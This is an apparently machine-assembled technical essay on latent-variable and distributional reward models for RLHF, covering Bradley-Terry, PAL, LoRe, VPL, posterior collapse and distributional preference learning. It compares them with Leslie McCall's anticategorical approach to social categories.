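# Latent-variable and distributional preference models as an anticategorical approach to AI alignment

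## Reward models, annotator disagreement and three attitudes to social categories

Latent-variable and distributional preference models are two kinds of reward model, the component that scores outputs when developers train an AI system on human judgements. Both start from the fact that people disagree about which outputs are good. A latent-variable model uses each person's choices to infer an unobserved type or position for that person, called a latent variable. A distributional model gives each output a spread of scores instead of a single score. Neither requires data on anyone's gender, nationality or religion. They can therefore be compared to what the sociologist Leslie McCall (2005), in *The Complexity of Intersectionality*, called the anticategorical approach, a position in feminist social theory whose proponents distrust fixed social categories altogether.

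### How choices become a score

Reward models are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025) divides into three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect preferences from people, called annotators, and train a reward model on those preferences. Finally, they have the language model produce outputs, score these with the reward model, and adjust the language model towards higher scores. An annotator usually reads a prompt with two responses and picks the better one, because people compare responses more easily and reliably than they assign them numbers (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026).

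To get from choices to scores, developers need an assumption about how the two are connected. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and which *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) calls the default objective for the task. Write r(x, A) for the score of response A to prompt x. Then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))] = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)),

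where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of three points gives 0.95. Training minimises the average of −log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)) over all the recorded choices, so the penalty is heavy wherever the response that the annotator rejected has the higher score. This is ordinary logistic regression on differences of scores. Only the differences count: adding ten points to every score changes no prediction, and for that reason a raw score does not measure how good a response is.

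Suppose 1,000 annotators each compare a brief answer with a detailed one, and 700 choose the brief one. The best-fitting reward gap is ln(700/300), or about 0.85, since σ(0.85) is 0.70. Two different populations could produce this result. In one, every annotator would pick the brief answer seven times in ten. In the other, 750 annotators pick it nine times in ten and 250 pick it one time in ten, which also gives 675 + 25 = 700 choices. Fitting the two groups separately would give gaps of +2.2 and −2.2. The pooled gap of 0.85 describes nobody in the second population, yet a language model trained on it will favour brief answers for all 1,000.

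A single score therefore leaves chance as the only explanation for a choice that goes against it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) presents the formula as a model that accommodates a "noisy or unreliable oracle", meaning the human labeller. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) simulates annotators by treating a "golden" score as the truth and counting every departure from it as a mislabelled example. One parameter, β, sets the quality of annotation, from purely random at zero to perfect at infinity. This is reasonable for simulation, but it cannot distinguish an annotator who disagrees with the score from one who makes a mistake.

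Annotators seem to disagree mostly for reasons other than errors in the responses. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) re-examined two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several annotators had judged each pair of responses. Preferences diverged in about 39 per cent of MultiPref pairs and 24 per cent of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting cases where every annotator saw a tie or a slight difference. The researchers then sorted a sample of the disagreements by cause. Response length played a part in 38 per cent of the MultiPref cases and 44 per cent of the HelpSteer2 cases, while errors in a response accounted for 14 and 24 per cent. The samples were small and the coders agreed with one another only moderately, so the exact shares are uncertain, but errors would have to be far more common than they found to be the main cause.

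The same researchers trained Bradley-Terry reward models on this data. Where the annotators agreed, a model trained on majority votes gave the favoured response an average probability of 0.79. Where most annotators had called a tie, it still gave one response 0.66, and where they split, the gaps between the two responses were much like those for agreement. In principle, a model trained on every individual choice should at least produce a smaller gap for a contested pair, but when Zhang and colleagues trained one, it also failed to distinguish contested pairs from settled ones. The difficulty in the arithmetic above would remain even if a model did better, because a small gap can mean that people do not much care or that they care a great deal and disagree.

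Whether developers should preserve annotators' disagreement depends on the role annotators play. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) finds that developers rarely make this role explicit and distinguishes three possibilities. If annotators extend the designers' judgement, a dissenting choice may well be a failure to follow the designers' instructions. If they supply independent evidence about a moral or social fact, dissent is a reason to be less certain about that fact. If they have some authority over the outcome, averaging away the minority's choices overrules that minority.

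### Demographic conditioning and inference from behaviour

Hidden context is anything that affects an annotator's choice but that the reward model does not receive, such as who the annotator is. Fitting one model to pooled choices without this context ranks outputs much as a Borda count would, a voting rule that gives an option one point for each option ranked below it on each ballot. Developers can supply some of the missing context or infer it.

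In demographic conditioning, developers record each annotator's group g, such as gender or country, and the score becomes r(x, A, g). *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) studies classifiers that predict individual annotators' labels, and adds a separate layer for each group to a network shared by all annotators. Other designs convert the group into an embedding, a list of numbers that the network takes in along with the text. If the group is the only detail recorded about annotators, both designs produce the same scores for everyone in a group.

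Inference from behaviour replaces the group label g with a latent variable z, which the model estimates from the annotator's other choices. Someone who has picked the shorter response in nine comparisons out of ten will get a z that favours short responses, whatever her nationality. Distributional models learn how widely scores for an output vary, without estimating a z for each person. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of 70 works, describes the trade-off between labels and inference. Recorded attributes show who is being compared, but they do not explain why any individual holds a view. Latent models can capture structure that demographics miss, but a component that predicts choices well need not correspond to any stable value or community.

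To compare the two remedies, researchers need to know who made each choice, which most preference datasets don't record. PRISM is the best-known exception. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries in late 2023. Participants answered a survey on their demographics and on how they wanted AI to behave, then held 8,011 conversations with language models on topics they chose. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider, which the researchers recorded as a number from 1 to 100. These ratings are easy to convert into pairwise choices. Each rating is linked to a pseudonymous identifier, which a latent-variable model can use to group one person's choices, and to a demographic profile, which demographic conditioning can use. *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised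 training, still drew on the dataset because few others have these features.

PRISM also gives some idea of how much groups and individuals differ. One model, llama-7b, falls seven places in the ranking when Kirk and colleagues count only participants in Asia. But rankings from random samples of 100 participants are very noisy, so some of the regional movement may be due to chance. Individuals preferred different answers even when their prompts matched, as when seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked in some form whether God exists. Everyone in the sample speaks English and works through one crowdwork platform, and the sample leans White, Western and educated, so any cluster a model finds in PRISM is a cluster among such people. The researchers were wary of the demographic labels they collected, and asked participants to describe their values in their own words to get beyond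 "essentialising associations with structured demographics alone".

### McCall's three approaches

That wariness has a long history in feminist scholarship, and McCall's article is the usual overview of it. The article is about intersectionality, the study of how gender, race, class and other dimensions of social life combine. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the term in the late 1980s, when critics were objecting that research on "women" had mostly been about white women. McCall asks how to study these combinations and sorts existing work by its stance towards categories.

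Scholars who take the anticategorical approach reject fixed categories because they think social life is too fluid for any category to be more than a "simplifying social fiction", and that language creates the divisions it appears to describe. They also object on political grounds, arguing that categories draw boundaries that exclude people and that exclusion leads to inequality. In their view, taking a category apart is therefore already a step against the inequality built on it. McCall traces the approach to the 1980s, when poststructuralist critics of modern thought and feminists of colour attacked the unitary category of "women" at about the same time. She adds that its adherents concede that no one fully escapes classification, since new systems of classification bring new relations of power.

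The intracategorical approach keeps social categories but studies the neglected intersections between them, typically by looking closely at one group. The approach began with Black women. Studies of gender had described white women and studies of race had described Black men, and combining the two did not give an account of Black women. Slavery forced Black women to work on a par with Black men, which made them more nearly equal to the men of their own race than white women were to theirs. It also left them more exposed to sexual violence, because whites did not think them worth protecting "as women". Writers who take this approach object to sweeping categories but do not deny that categories have real effects on people's lives.

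McCall's own work follows the intercategorical approach, in which a researcher provisionally adopts existing categories to measure inequality between groups. She uses categories because researchers can't tell whether a gap between groups is growing without first defining the groups. Using 1989 data, she compared wages across American cities by gender, race and education. In Dallas, the gap between men and women was smaller than the urban average overall but larger among the college-educated. In Detroit, it was larger overall but smaller among the college-educated. She thought affirmative action better suited to places like Detroit, and minimum-wage campaigns to places like Dallas. A single figure for inequality would have hidden these differences, as would refusing to sort people by gender and education. The method can also reveal that a supposed difference between groups is small. Some work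 on AI data already takes a similar approach. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) uses multilevel statistical models to estimate how raters' overlapping demographics jointly affect their judgements of what is safe.

McCall prefers one of the three approaches but does not claim to refute the others, and she regards all three as consistent with feminist research. In a commentary also titled *The Complexity of Intersectionality*, Rodó-de-Zárate and Jorba (2012) say they think the anticategorical approach is incompatible with the other two. They also complain that McCall's statistics restate the complexity of inequality without explaining it, and that she treats her categories more rigidly than her approach requires.

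### Reification, and whether "anticategorical" fits

These debates share the danger of reification, which means treating a classification that people made as if it were a natural fact about those classified. Suppose a developer conditions a reward model on demographics by giving it "woman" as an input, and women in the data split 60 to 40 over a pair of responses. The model learns a score gap of ln(60/40), about 0.41, and applies it to every woman. The 40 per cent are then in the same position as the minority of 250 described earlier, except that the score is now presented as what women want. This hides the variation among women and attributes to them the false common essence to which feminists of colour objected.

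A national label such as "Indians" carries the same risk, and probably a larger one, because it covers so many people. Wu and Bodhwani note that a model may reproduce a country's apparent dominant norm while missing substantial disagreement within it, and that the meaning of a demographic label can shift between surveys. The statistics can also be unstable. *Who and What?* (2026) fits the same model to two separate sets of annotators from D3CODE, a collection of judgements about offensive text. An effect linking the label "Egypt" to abusive words appeared in only one set. The effect may be real but hard to detect in samples of this kind, yet a developer who had seen only the set where it appeared would have built it into a model as a fact about Egyptians.

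A model that never receives the label cannot make that mistake, which is the reason for calling it anticategorical. The term is an interpretation, since no paper on reward models appears to describe its own method that way. Wu and Bodhwani classify such methods under inferred representations and latent structure. Turcios, Smith and colleagues (2025) do bring intersectionality to machine learning in *A Preliminary Framework for Intersectionality in ML Pipelines*, but they build on Crenshaw, the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins and the Combahee River Collective, a Black feminist group. The resemblance is also partial. Anticategorical scholars study how a category such as "woman" came about and whom it serves, whereas a reward model without demographic inputs only leaves the category out. Turcios and colleagues also warn against forcing people rigidly into equations, and this warning applies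 to an inferred type at least as well as to a recorded one.

People can disagree about whether learning preferences from choices alone avoids what critics dislike about social categories. One view is that it does, because people's own choices determine where they are placed and nobody assigns them to a group beforehand. Critics can reply that a cluster of preferences is also a category, and a worse one to live under if it has no name and nobody can look inside it. One can also welcome the models and still insist on using McCall's provisional categories alongside them, since a developer with no record of gender or country cannot check whether the model serves women or Indians worse than others. Choosing between these views requires knowing whether the types exist in the data or come from the modeller's decisions, how closely they follow demographic lines, and whether the people they describe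 can inspect and contest them.

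## How a model infers an annotator's hidden type

A latent-variable model must infer a description of a person from a handful of their choices. Depending on the design, it may assign the person to one type, represent them as a combination of several prototypes, or place them at a point in a continuous space. This matters for the comparison with McCall, because sorting annotators into five types is much closer to using social categories than giving each annotator their own coordinates is.

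### One type for each annotator

In a discrete mixture, the developer chooses a number of types, K, and assumes that every annotator belongs to exactly one. Each type k has its own reward function rₖ and makes up a share πₖ of the annotators. Nobody has recorded who belongs where, so training fits the shares and the reward functions together, by maximising the probability of what each annotator chose:

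P(all of an annotator's choices) = Σₖ πₖ × Πⱼ σ(rₖ(winnerⱼ) − rₖ(loserⱼ)).

The product runs over her comparisons j, and the sum over the types. Because the product is inside the sum, a single type has to account for all her choices. Developers commonly fit such models by expectation-maximisation. It alternates between computing the probability that each annotator belongs to each type and refitting each type's reward function with the annotators' choices weighted by those probabilities.

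Suppose training has produced two equally common types of annotator, "concise" and "detailed". Given a concise answer and a detailed one, the concise type chooses the concise answer with probability 0.9, and the detailed type does so with probability 0.3. A new annotator makes three such comparisons and picks the concise answer every time. Someone of the concise type would do that with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, and someone of the detailed type with probability 0.3³ = 0.027. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she is of the concise type is 0.729/(0.729 + 0.027), or 0.96. If she had picked the concise answer only twice, the two figures would be 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.243 and 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 = 0.189, and the probability would be 0.56, barely above the initial 0.5. To predict her next choice, the model averages over the types. It gives the concise answer a probability of 0.88 after three out of three,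 0.64 after two out of three, and 0.6 for someone with no history.

A model can infer an annotator's type only if the data show which choices came from the same annotator. Pooled choices cannot be used to distinguish a divided population from a uniform one, as in the earlier example of brief and detailed answers. The difference appears when choices are grouped by annotator. Among 1,000 annotators who make three comparisons each, about 378 would pick the brief answer every time if there are two types, compared with 216 if everyone picks it with probability 0.6.

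The design also works poorly for annotators who fall between types, such as the one who picked the concise answer two times in three. If she keeps to that rate, the probability that she is of the concise type rises slowly, to 0.68 after nine comparisons, and eventually approaches 1. The model then predicts that she will choose the concise answer nine times in ten, although her actual rate is still two in three. A third type might fit her better, but the developer decides how many types to allow, and some people will probably still fall between them.

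### Weighted averages of prototypes

Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, let annotators fall between types. They took the ideal point model from psychology, in which a person has a favourite position in a space of options and prefers whatever lies closer to it. In PAL, an annotator's ideal point a is a weighted average of K prototypes pₖ that all annotators share:

a = Σₖ wₖpₖ, where no weight wₖ is negative and the weights add up to 1.

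The probability that she prefers response A to response B for prompt x is

P(A preferred to B) = h(‖f(x, B) − f(a)‖² − ‖f(x, A) − f(a)‖²).

The double bars stand for distance, and h is any increasing function that turns a difference of zero into 0.5, such as σ. The mapping f is a small neural network, which Chen and colleagues train because distances between a language model's raw embeddings may not match people's sense of which responses are similar.

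Suppose answers lie on a line from 0, the tersest, to 4, the most detailed, with a prototype at each end, and f leaves positions unchanged. An annotator with weights of 0.75 on the terse prototype and 0.25 on the detailed one has her ideal point at 1. With σ as h, she prefers an answer at 1 to an answer at 3 with probability σ(4 − 0) = 0.98, and to an answer at 0 with probability σ(1 − 0) = 0.73. She can therefore like short answers without liking the shortest best, a taste that neither prototype has. In a variant of PAL, the ideal point also depends on the prompt, so someone can want brevity in a factual answer and detail in a recipe.

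Training starts with random prototypes and weights, then adjusts them and f until the predictions match the recorded choices. For a new annotator, the developer keeps the prototypes and f fixed and fits only her K weights, which requires far fewer choices than training a reward model from scratch.

Chen and colleagues got their best results on populations they had built themselves. In one test they used Anthropic's Persona dataset, which lists, for each of many personalities, 500 statements that fit it and 500 that do not. They simulated people who each had one of two to six interests, such as art, literature or mathematics, and who agreed or disagreed with statements accordingly. As K approached the true number of interests, accuracy on new questions rose to 100 per cent, provided there were enough people and enough answers. This could require a lot of data, since some runs used 10,000 people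 per interest and 1,000 answers from each. In another test, the researchers took real people's choices between AI-generated images and added colour filters to create two groups with opposing tastes in colour. At the strongest setting, PAL predicted 95.2 per cent of choices, compared with 75.4 per cent for a model with a single reward function.

The advantage disappeared with real annotators. On a dataset of people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts, PAL predicted 59.3 per cent of choices with one prototype, 59.7 per cent with five and 59.5 per cent with ten. Chen and colleagues attribute this to how such datasets are collected. The organisers of the summary dataset gave annotators a strict rubric and kept only those who agreed well enough with the researchers' own answers. In the training data for the image dataset, people who judged the same pair agreed 94 per cent of the time.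 Recruitment could plausibly have removed the disagreement before any model was trained on the data, but the summary results cannot confirm this, because a method that was bad at detecting real disagreement would produce similar accuracies.

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, apply the weights to scores instead of points. LoRe (low-rank reward modelling) has K basis rewards Rₖ, and an annotator's own reward function is

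r(x, A) = Σₖ wₖRₖ(x, A),

again with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. The idea comes from recommender systems, which fill the gaps in a large table of people and items by assuming that a few underlying patterns can generate every row. With language models the items are all possible pairs of prompt and response, far too many for a table, so LoRe uses a network that outputs K scores for any pair. In the simplest version this is a single learned matrix on top of a frozen reward model. Training fits the basis rewards and everyone's weights together. It averages the error within each annotator's choices before adding up across annotators, so that someone who made 200 comparisons counts no more than someone who made ten.

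LoRe can represent the annotator whom the discrete mixture could not. If the two basis rewards are those of the concise and detailed types, the concise answer scores ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 higher under the first and 0.85 lower under the second. For an annotator with weights of 0.5 and 0.5, the gap is 0.67, so she chooses the concise answer with probability 0.66, close to two-thirds. Her weight of 0.5 describes her taste, whereas the 0.56 in the mixture expressed uncertainty about which type she belonged to.

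Bose and colleagues show that the prompt-dependent variant of PAL is a special case of their formula. They report that on several preference datasets their method, LoRe, predicts the choices of people absent from the training data better than earlier methods do. They also say that LoRe "avoids rigid user categorization". This seems right about individuals, who can have any combination of weights, but less so about the basis rewards. There are only K of them, everyone's tastes must be a blend of them, and a newcomer cannot change them.

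That last feature also makes the method easy to extend. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, proposes learning the basis rewards once and then recruiting new annotators from time to time as values change. The new annotators answer a small set of the original questions, and the developer fits only their weights. The resulting reward models act as a jury. Each ranks a language model's proposed responses, and a voting rule picks the winner. Freedman drops the ban on negative weights, so one annotator can dislike what another likes without a separate basis reward for each direction. The trial used simulated annotators from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, with different weights on moral concerns such as care, authority and purity, so it does not show whether basis rewards learned from one generation of real people could express the values of the next.

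### A position in a continuous space

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) presents variational preference learning (VPL), which describes an annotator by a vector z, without using prototypes. The score, r(x, A, z), depends on z. A neural network called the encoder estimates z from a few pairs of responses that the annotator has already judged. First, a frozen language model turns each prompt and response into an embedding. The encoder then combines the two embeddings in each pair, combines the pairs, and outputs a mean and a variance for each dimension of z. These define a bell curve over the possible values of her z, which can narrow as she judges more pairs. During training, the system draws a z from this distribution. A second network, the decoder, takes this z and the embedding of another response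 and outputs the score.

Write D for the annotator's choices and q(z | D) for the distribution that the encoder produces from them. Training maximises

E[log σ(r(x, winner, z) − r(x, loser, z))] − β × KL(q(z | D) ‖ p(z)),

where E is the average over values of z drawn from q. This average measures fit to the choices, just as in Bradley-Terry training except that the score now depends on z. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is a penalty for departing from the prior p(z), a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 that stands for what the model assumes about an annotator before seeing any of her choices. The constant β sets how heavily the penalty counts. In one dimension, a bell curve with mean μ and variance s² has a divergence of ½(μ² + s² − 1 − ln s²) from this prior. Placing someone at a mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5 therefore costs 2.3, and returning the prior unchanged costs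 nothing.

The penalty keeps the annotators' positions close together and overlapping, so that the scores also make sense for new annotators. Without it, the encoder could give every annotator in the data an isolated position, and the decoder would have had no training on anyone who landed in between. The whole expression is a lower bound on the quantity that Poddar and colleagues would ideally maximise, the probability of the choices averaged over every possible z, which takes too much computation to calculate directly.

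Scores for different values of z came out on very different scales, which disrupts the training of a system that must serve many people at once. Poddar and colleagues therefore replaced each score with the option's average probability of winning against other options in the data, which always lies between 0 and 1. They also had the system choose the questions for each new person whose answers should narrow the distribution over z most, since a pair that everyone judges alike gives no information about z. In simulated control tasks, this achieved the same performance with half as many questions.

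All the main experiments, including those on language, used simulated annotators. In the Pets dataset, two annotators agree on the best and worst of four animals but disagree about the order of the other two. On the comparisons where they disagree, VPL predicted every choice correctly, while a Bradley-Terry model predicted 63 per cent. Poddar and colleagues built the harder datasets from UltraFeedback, a collection of responses that GPT-4 had scored on several qualities. In UF-P-2, one annotator always picks the more helpful response and the other the more honest one. UF-P-4 adds an annotator who favours following instructions and another who favours truthfulness. With GPT-2 as the underlying language model, VPL predicted 75 per cent of choices in UF-P-2 and 61 per cent in UF-P-4, compared with 50 and 53 per cent for Bradley-Terry.

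These gaps are large partly because the researchers removed the pairs on which all the simulated annotators agreed. On the remaining pairs in UF-P-2, a model with one score per response can hardly do better than chance. The results therefore measure how well VPL tells two known types apart when predicting their choices depends on it, not how often real people disagree in this way. Plots of z also form clusters that match the simulated types, as expected from data with two or four sharply different rules for choosing. Poddar and colleagues name the lack of large, realistic datasets as a key limitation. They did test a more realistic condition by reversing some of the answers from which the encoder infers z. VPL still did better than the alternatives with a quarter of these answers reversed. With half reversed, the answers carry no information about the person, and VPL did no better than Bradley-Terry.

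### Posterior collapse

The training objective allows the encoder to return the prior for every annotator. The penalty is then zero, and the decoder can still predict many choices from the text of the responses alone. But everyone gets the same scores, so the system works as an ordinary reward model instead of a personalised one. Researchers call this posterior collapse when it happens in variational autoencoders, the family of models from which VPL derives. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, say they are the first to report it in preference learning.

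Kim and Kim detected collapse by counting active units, the dimensions of z whose mean varies noticeably from one annotator to another. On UF-P-4, VPL had no active units with either of two Llama 3 models at any of three values of β. On UF-P-2, about 90 per cent of the dimensions were active in both models when β was 3 × 10⁻⁶, but none were when β was ten times smaller. Since the lighter penalty went with total collapse, the result fits Kim and Kim's explanation better than it fits the idea that too heavy a penalty causes collapse. They propose that noisy choices about long and varied texts are hard to compress into a vector, so z is unreliable early in training, and the decoder, which receives the full prompt and response anyway, learns to ignore it. After that, making z informative doesn't reduce the encoder's loss.

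A simple experiment led them to a remedy. They took an annotator's pairs and swapped the chosen and rejected response in each, which creates a fictitious annotator with exactly opposite tastes. A model that has learned anything about people should place these two far apart. In a collapsed VPL model, the encoder gave them the same mean and the same variance. In a working one, the mean changed sign under the swap and the variance stayed the same. Kim and Kim therefore added a term to the training loss that rewards this mirror pattern:

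½(1 + cos(μ, μ′)) + η × ½(1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ′)),

where μ and ℓ are the vectors of means and log-variances for the annotator, μ′ and ℓ′ are those for her opposite, cos is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones, and η is a weight, usually 0.1. The term is zero when the means are exactly opposed and the log-variances point in the same direction.

Their full method, Swap-guided Preference Learning (SPL), has two further parts. The first is a series of transformations that reshapes the bell curve into a more complicated distribution, which may have several peaks. Information that reverses when the choices are swapped controls how these transformations shift z, and information that stays the same controls how they stretch it. The second is a changed decoder, in which z rescales and shifts the embedding of the response, so that an uncertain z can have less influence on the score.

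On UF-P-4, SPL kept 82 per cent of dimensions active with the smaller Llama model and 96 per cent with the larger one. Its accuracy was 61.6 and 62.2 per cent respectively, compared with about 57 per cent for both VPL and Bradley-Terry. Adding only the mirror term to VPL left the larger model fully collapsed, and adding only the transformations activated just 11 per cent of the dimensions. Adding both activated 94 per cent. The new decoder made little difference until Kim and Kim reversed a quarter of the choices. SPL then scored 61.4 per cent with the new decoder and 58.1 per cent without it.

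A model's z can avoid collapse and still add little to accuracy. In the UF-P-2 runs where about 90 per cent of VPL's dimensions were active, its accuracy was within 0.2 points of a Bradley-Terry model's, and SPL added only about one point. When the researchers supplied two to four pairs per annotator on UF-P-4, VPL had active dimensions but did no better than Bradley-Terry, and SPL's lead shrank to 1.2 points. Developers should therefore check that z varies and also compare the model's predictions with those of an unpersonalised model to see whether it has learned anything about its users.

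Bradley-Terry scored about 62 per cent on UF-P-2 in Kim and Kim's experiments but 50 per cent in those of Poddar and colleagues. A different language model can hardly explain this gap if every test pair split the two types evenly, so the two groups probably prepared the data differently. The fall in VPL's score from 75 to 62 per cent is therefore weak evidence that the original result was wrong. The direct signs of collapse are stronger evidence of a problem with the method, although they too come from simulated annotators.

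Other recent papers keep the basic design but change parts of it. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) reports that VPL failed in two simulated control tasks, one with a humanoid and one with a robot arm in a kitchen, when the encoder began to output undefined values for the mean of z and training ended. The paper calls this posterior collapse too, but this numerical breakdown is easier to notice than a model that ignores z, which may still seem to work. The paper's own methods predicted the choices of new simulated users better than VPL did. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026) builds on VPL with a prior based on the Gumbel-Softmax distribution, a smooth approximation to picking one category out of several. This appears to move a continuous design partway back towards discrete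 types.

### Real annotators and linked choices

*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) tested PAL and VPL on choices by 854 real people. Most came from PRISM and 131 from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare answers from two unnamed language models. The researchers kept only people with at least five recorded preferences, questions that seemed to leave room for personal taste, and pairs of answers on which five AI judges disagreed strongly. They then measured how often each method predicted the choices of people set aside for testing. The figures below are for Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters.

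| Accuracy (%) | Chatbot Arena, 3B | Chatbot Arena, 8B | PRISM, 3B | PRISM, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAL | 60.6 | 56.7 | 56.8 | 54.2 |
| VPL | 56.7 | 54.9 | 58.3 | 58.2 |
| Bradley-Terry, not personalised | 69.0 | 68.3 | 61.7 | 64.3 |

Guessing would score 50 per cent, so both personalised methods, PAL and VPL, learned something, but the Bradley-Terry model, which treats everyone alike, did better in every column. The comparison somewhat favours the Bradley-Terry model, because it needs no history for each person and Ryan and colleagues trained it on the full, unfiltered datasets. Margins of error were also wide, at about five or six points for Chatbot Arena and under two for PRISM. The results suggest that, with histories this short, a developer may gain more from additional data about people in general than from a model of hidden types.

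The histories were short, with a median of seven preference pairs per person in Chatbot Arena and 22 in PRISM. The PRISM figure overstates what is known about each person, because someone who rates four answers to one message produces six pairs, all on the same topic. In the example of the two types, even a run of independent choices can leave the model's estimate of a person's type almost unchanged.

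Ryan and colleagues also compared past choices with demographic details as predictors of a person's preferences, and concluded that past choices were more valuable. On PRISM, with an 8-billion-parameter model, VPL scored 58.2 per cent, against 54.1 for a language model prompted with the person's demographics. Some of that difference may be due to training, because VPL had learned from preference data and the prompted model had not. The researchers' own method, SynthesizeMe, allows a closer comparison because it also relies on prompts, which contain a written sketch of the person, examples of their past choices, or both. With a 70-billion-parameter model, its best version scored 57.8 per cent and the demographic prompt scored 53.9. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the demographic prompt did better, by 55.0 to 52.2. Past choices seem to be more informative, but apparently only for a model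 capable enough to interpret them.

None of these methods use demographic labels, but they usually need a record of which judgments came from the same person. PAL and LoRe fit weights for each annotator, and VPL's encoder needs several pairs judged by the same person. Poddar and colleagues say this is the only requirement beyond those of standard training, and that developers can easily meet it by questioning annotators in batches. Existing datasets often have too few judgments per person. Chatbot Arena's 33,000 conversations came from 13,383 people, an average of about two and a half each. Ryan and colleagues could generate training personas for only 4,169 of 23,025 entries from that site because the other people had too little data.

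A developer can therefore leave out gender and nationality but must keep an identifier that links each person's choices, and must collect enough choices from each person. The finished system also needs some choices from a new user before it can adapt to her. In the language experiments with VPL, she would provide these by answering a short survey of two to eight questions. PAL can serve someone who has answered no questions, but it gives her the average ideal point of the people in its training data.

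## How a model represents the spread of preferences without types

Developers can also represent disagreement without recording which choices came from the same person. They train a reward model to give each response a distribution of scores, which should be wide when people judge the response differently and narrow when they agree. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) introduced this approach to RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning*, after working out what an ordinary reward model learns when something outside its inputs affects people's choices.

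### Hidden context and the Borda count

Hidden context includes the annotator's identity, the instructions she followed, facts about her situation that the prompt leaves out, and passing errors of judgement. Siththaranjan and colleagues write u(a, z) for the value of response a when the hidden context is z, and assume that an annotator picks the response with the higher value given her z. A reward model that never receives z must still assign each response a single score.

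Bradley-Terry training provably ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the average probability that a response wins against the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, with every pair compared equally often, and a model that can give each response any score. At the best fit, the model's predicted win rate for a response, averaged over its opponents, equals the response's actual win rate. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores have the same order as the actual win rates.

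One of their proofs uses an example with three responses. Sixty per cent of people value A at 10 and the rest value it at 0. Ninety per cent value B at 3 and the rest value it at 1, while everyone values C at 2. A has the highest average value (6, against 2.8 for B and 2 for C), and 60 per cent of people prefer it to either alternative. But 90 per cent prefer B to C, so B wins 65 per cent of its comparisons while A wins 60 per cent, and the reward model ranks B first. Without C in the data, it would rank A first. Borda counts also give people a reason to misreport their preferences. If everyone who favours A falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's win rate would fall to 35 per cent and A would come first.

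The Borda ranking matches the ranking by average value if hidden context only adds random noise that is independent and identically distributed across responses. This assumption describes careless clicking reasonably well, but it fits poorly when a particular response matters a great deal to some people. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers. Most of the customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training therefore makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which slightly benefits most users but greatly harms those who need the money.

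Suppose, for example, that 80 per cent of users lose 1 unit from hearing about the grant and 20 per cent gain 10. The average effect is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = +1.2, yet only 20 per cent of users prefer to hear about it. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to this one pair scores the response that mentions the grant 1.39 lower than the one that omits it.

A better algorithm could not recover the average from the same choices, because every user would choose the same way if the 20 per cent gained 1 instead of 10, even though the average effect would then be −0.6. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that any algorithm applied to comparisons will fail to rank responses by their average value for some population, even with unlimited data. They do not claim that the average is always the better goal. A Borda count limits the influence of people with extreme preferences, which harms the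 low-income students here, but the researchers note that catering to the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous" elsewhere.

### Scores as distributions

Distributional preference learning (DPL) replaces the single score with an estimate of how u(a, z) varies as z varies. In the mean-and-variance version, a network outputs a mean μ(a) and a standard deviation σ(a) for each response, which define a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. The model's probability that an annotator prefers a to b is the probability that a random draw from a's curve exceeds an independent draw from b's. Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability for each recorded choice of a over b:

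−log Φ( (μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²) ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 falls below t.

If a has a mean of 2, b has a mean of 0 and both standard deviations are 1, the model predicts that 92 per cent will choose a. Raising a's standard deviation alone to 5 reduces this to 65 per cent. A Bradley-Terry model could fit the second figure only by bringing the scores closer together. Both explanations fit a single pair equally well, but they make different predictions over many pairs, because a response with a wide distribution will sometimes beat much better responses and sometimes lose to much worse ones.

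The other version is called categorical, but its categories are score levels, not social groups. The developer chooses a set of evenly spaced levels (ten in the experiments), and the network outputs a probability for each. The probability that a beats b is the chance that a's level is higher, plus half the chance of a tie. This version can represent a response that half of people love and half hate by putting probability at both ends and none in the middle. However, the loss depends only on which of two levels is higher, not on how far apart they are, so the choices provide no evidence for or against the developer's assumption of even spacing.

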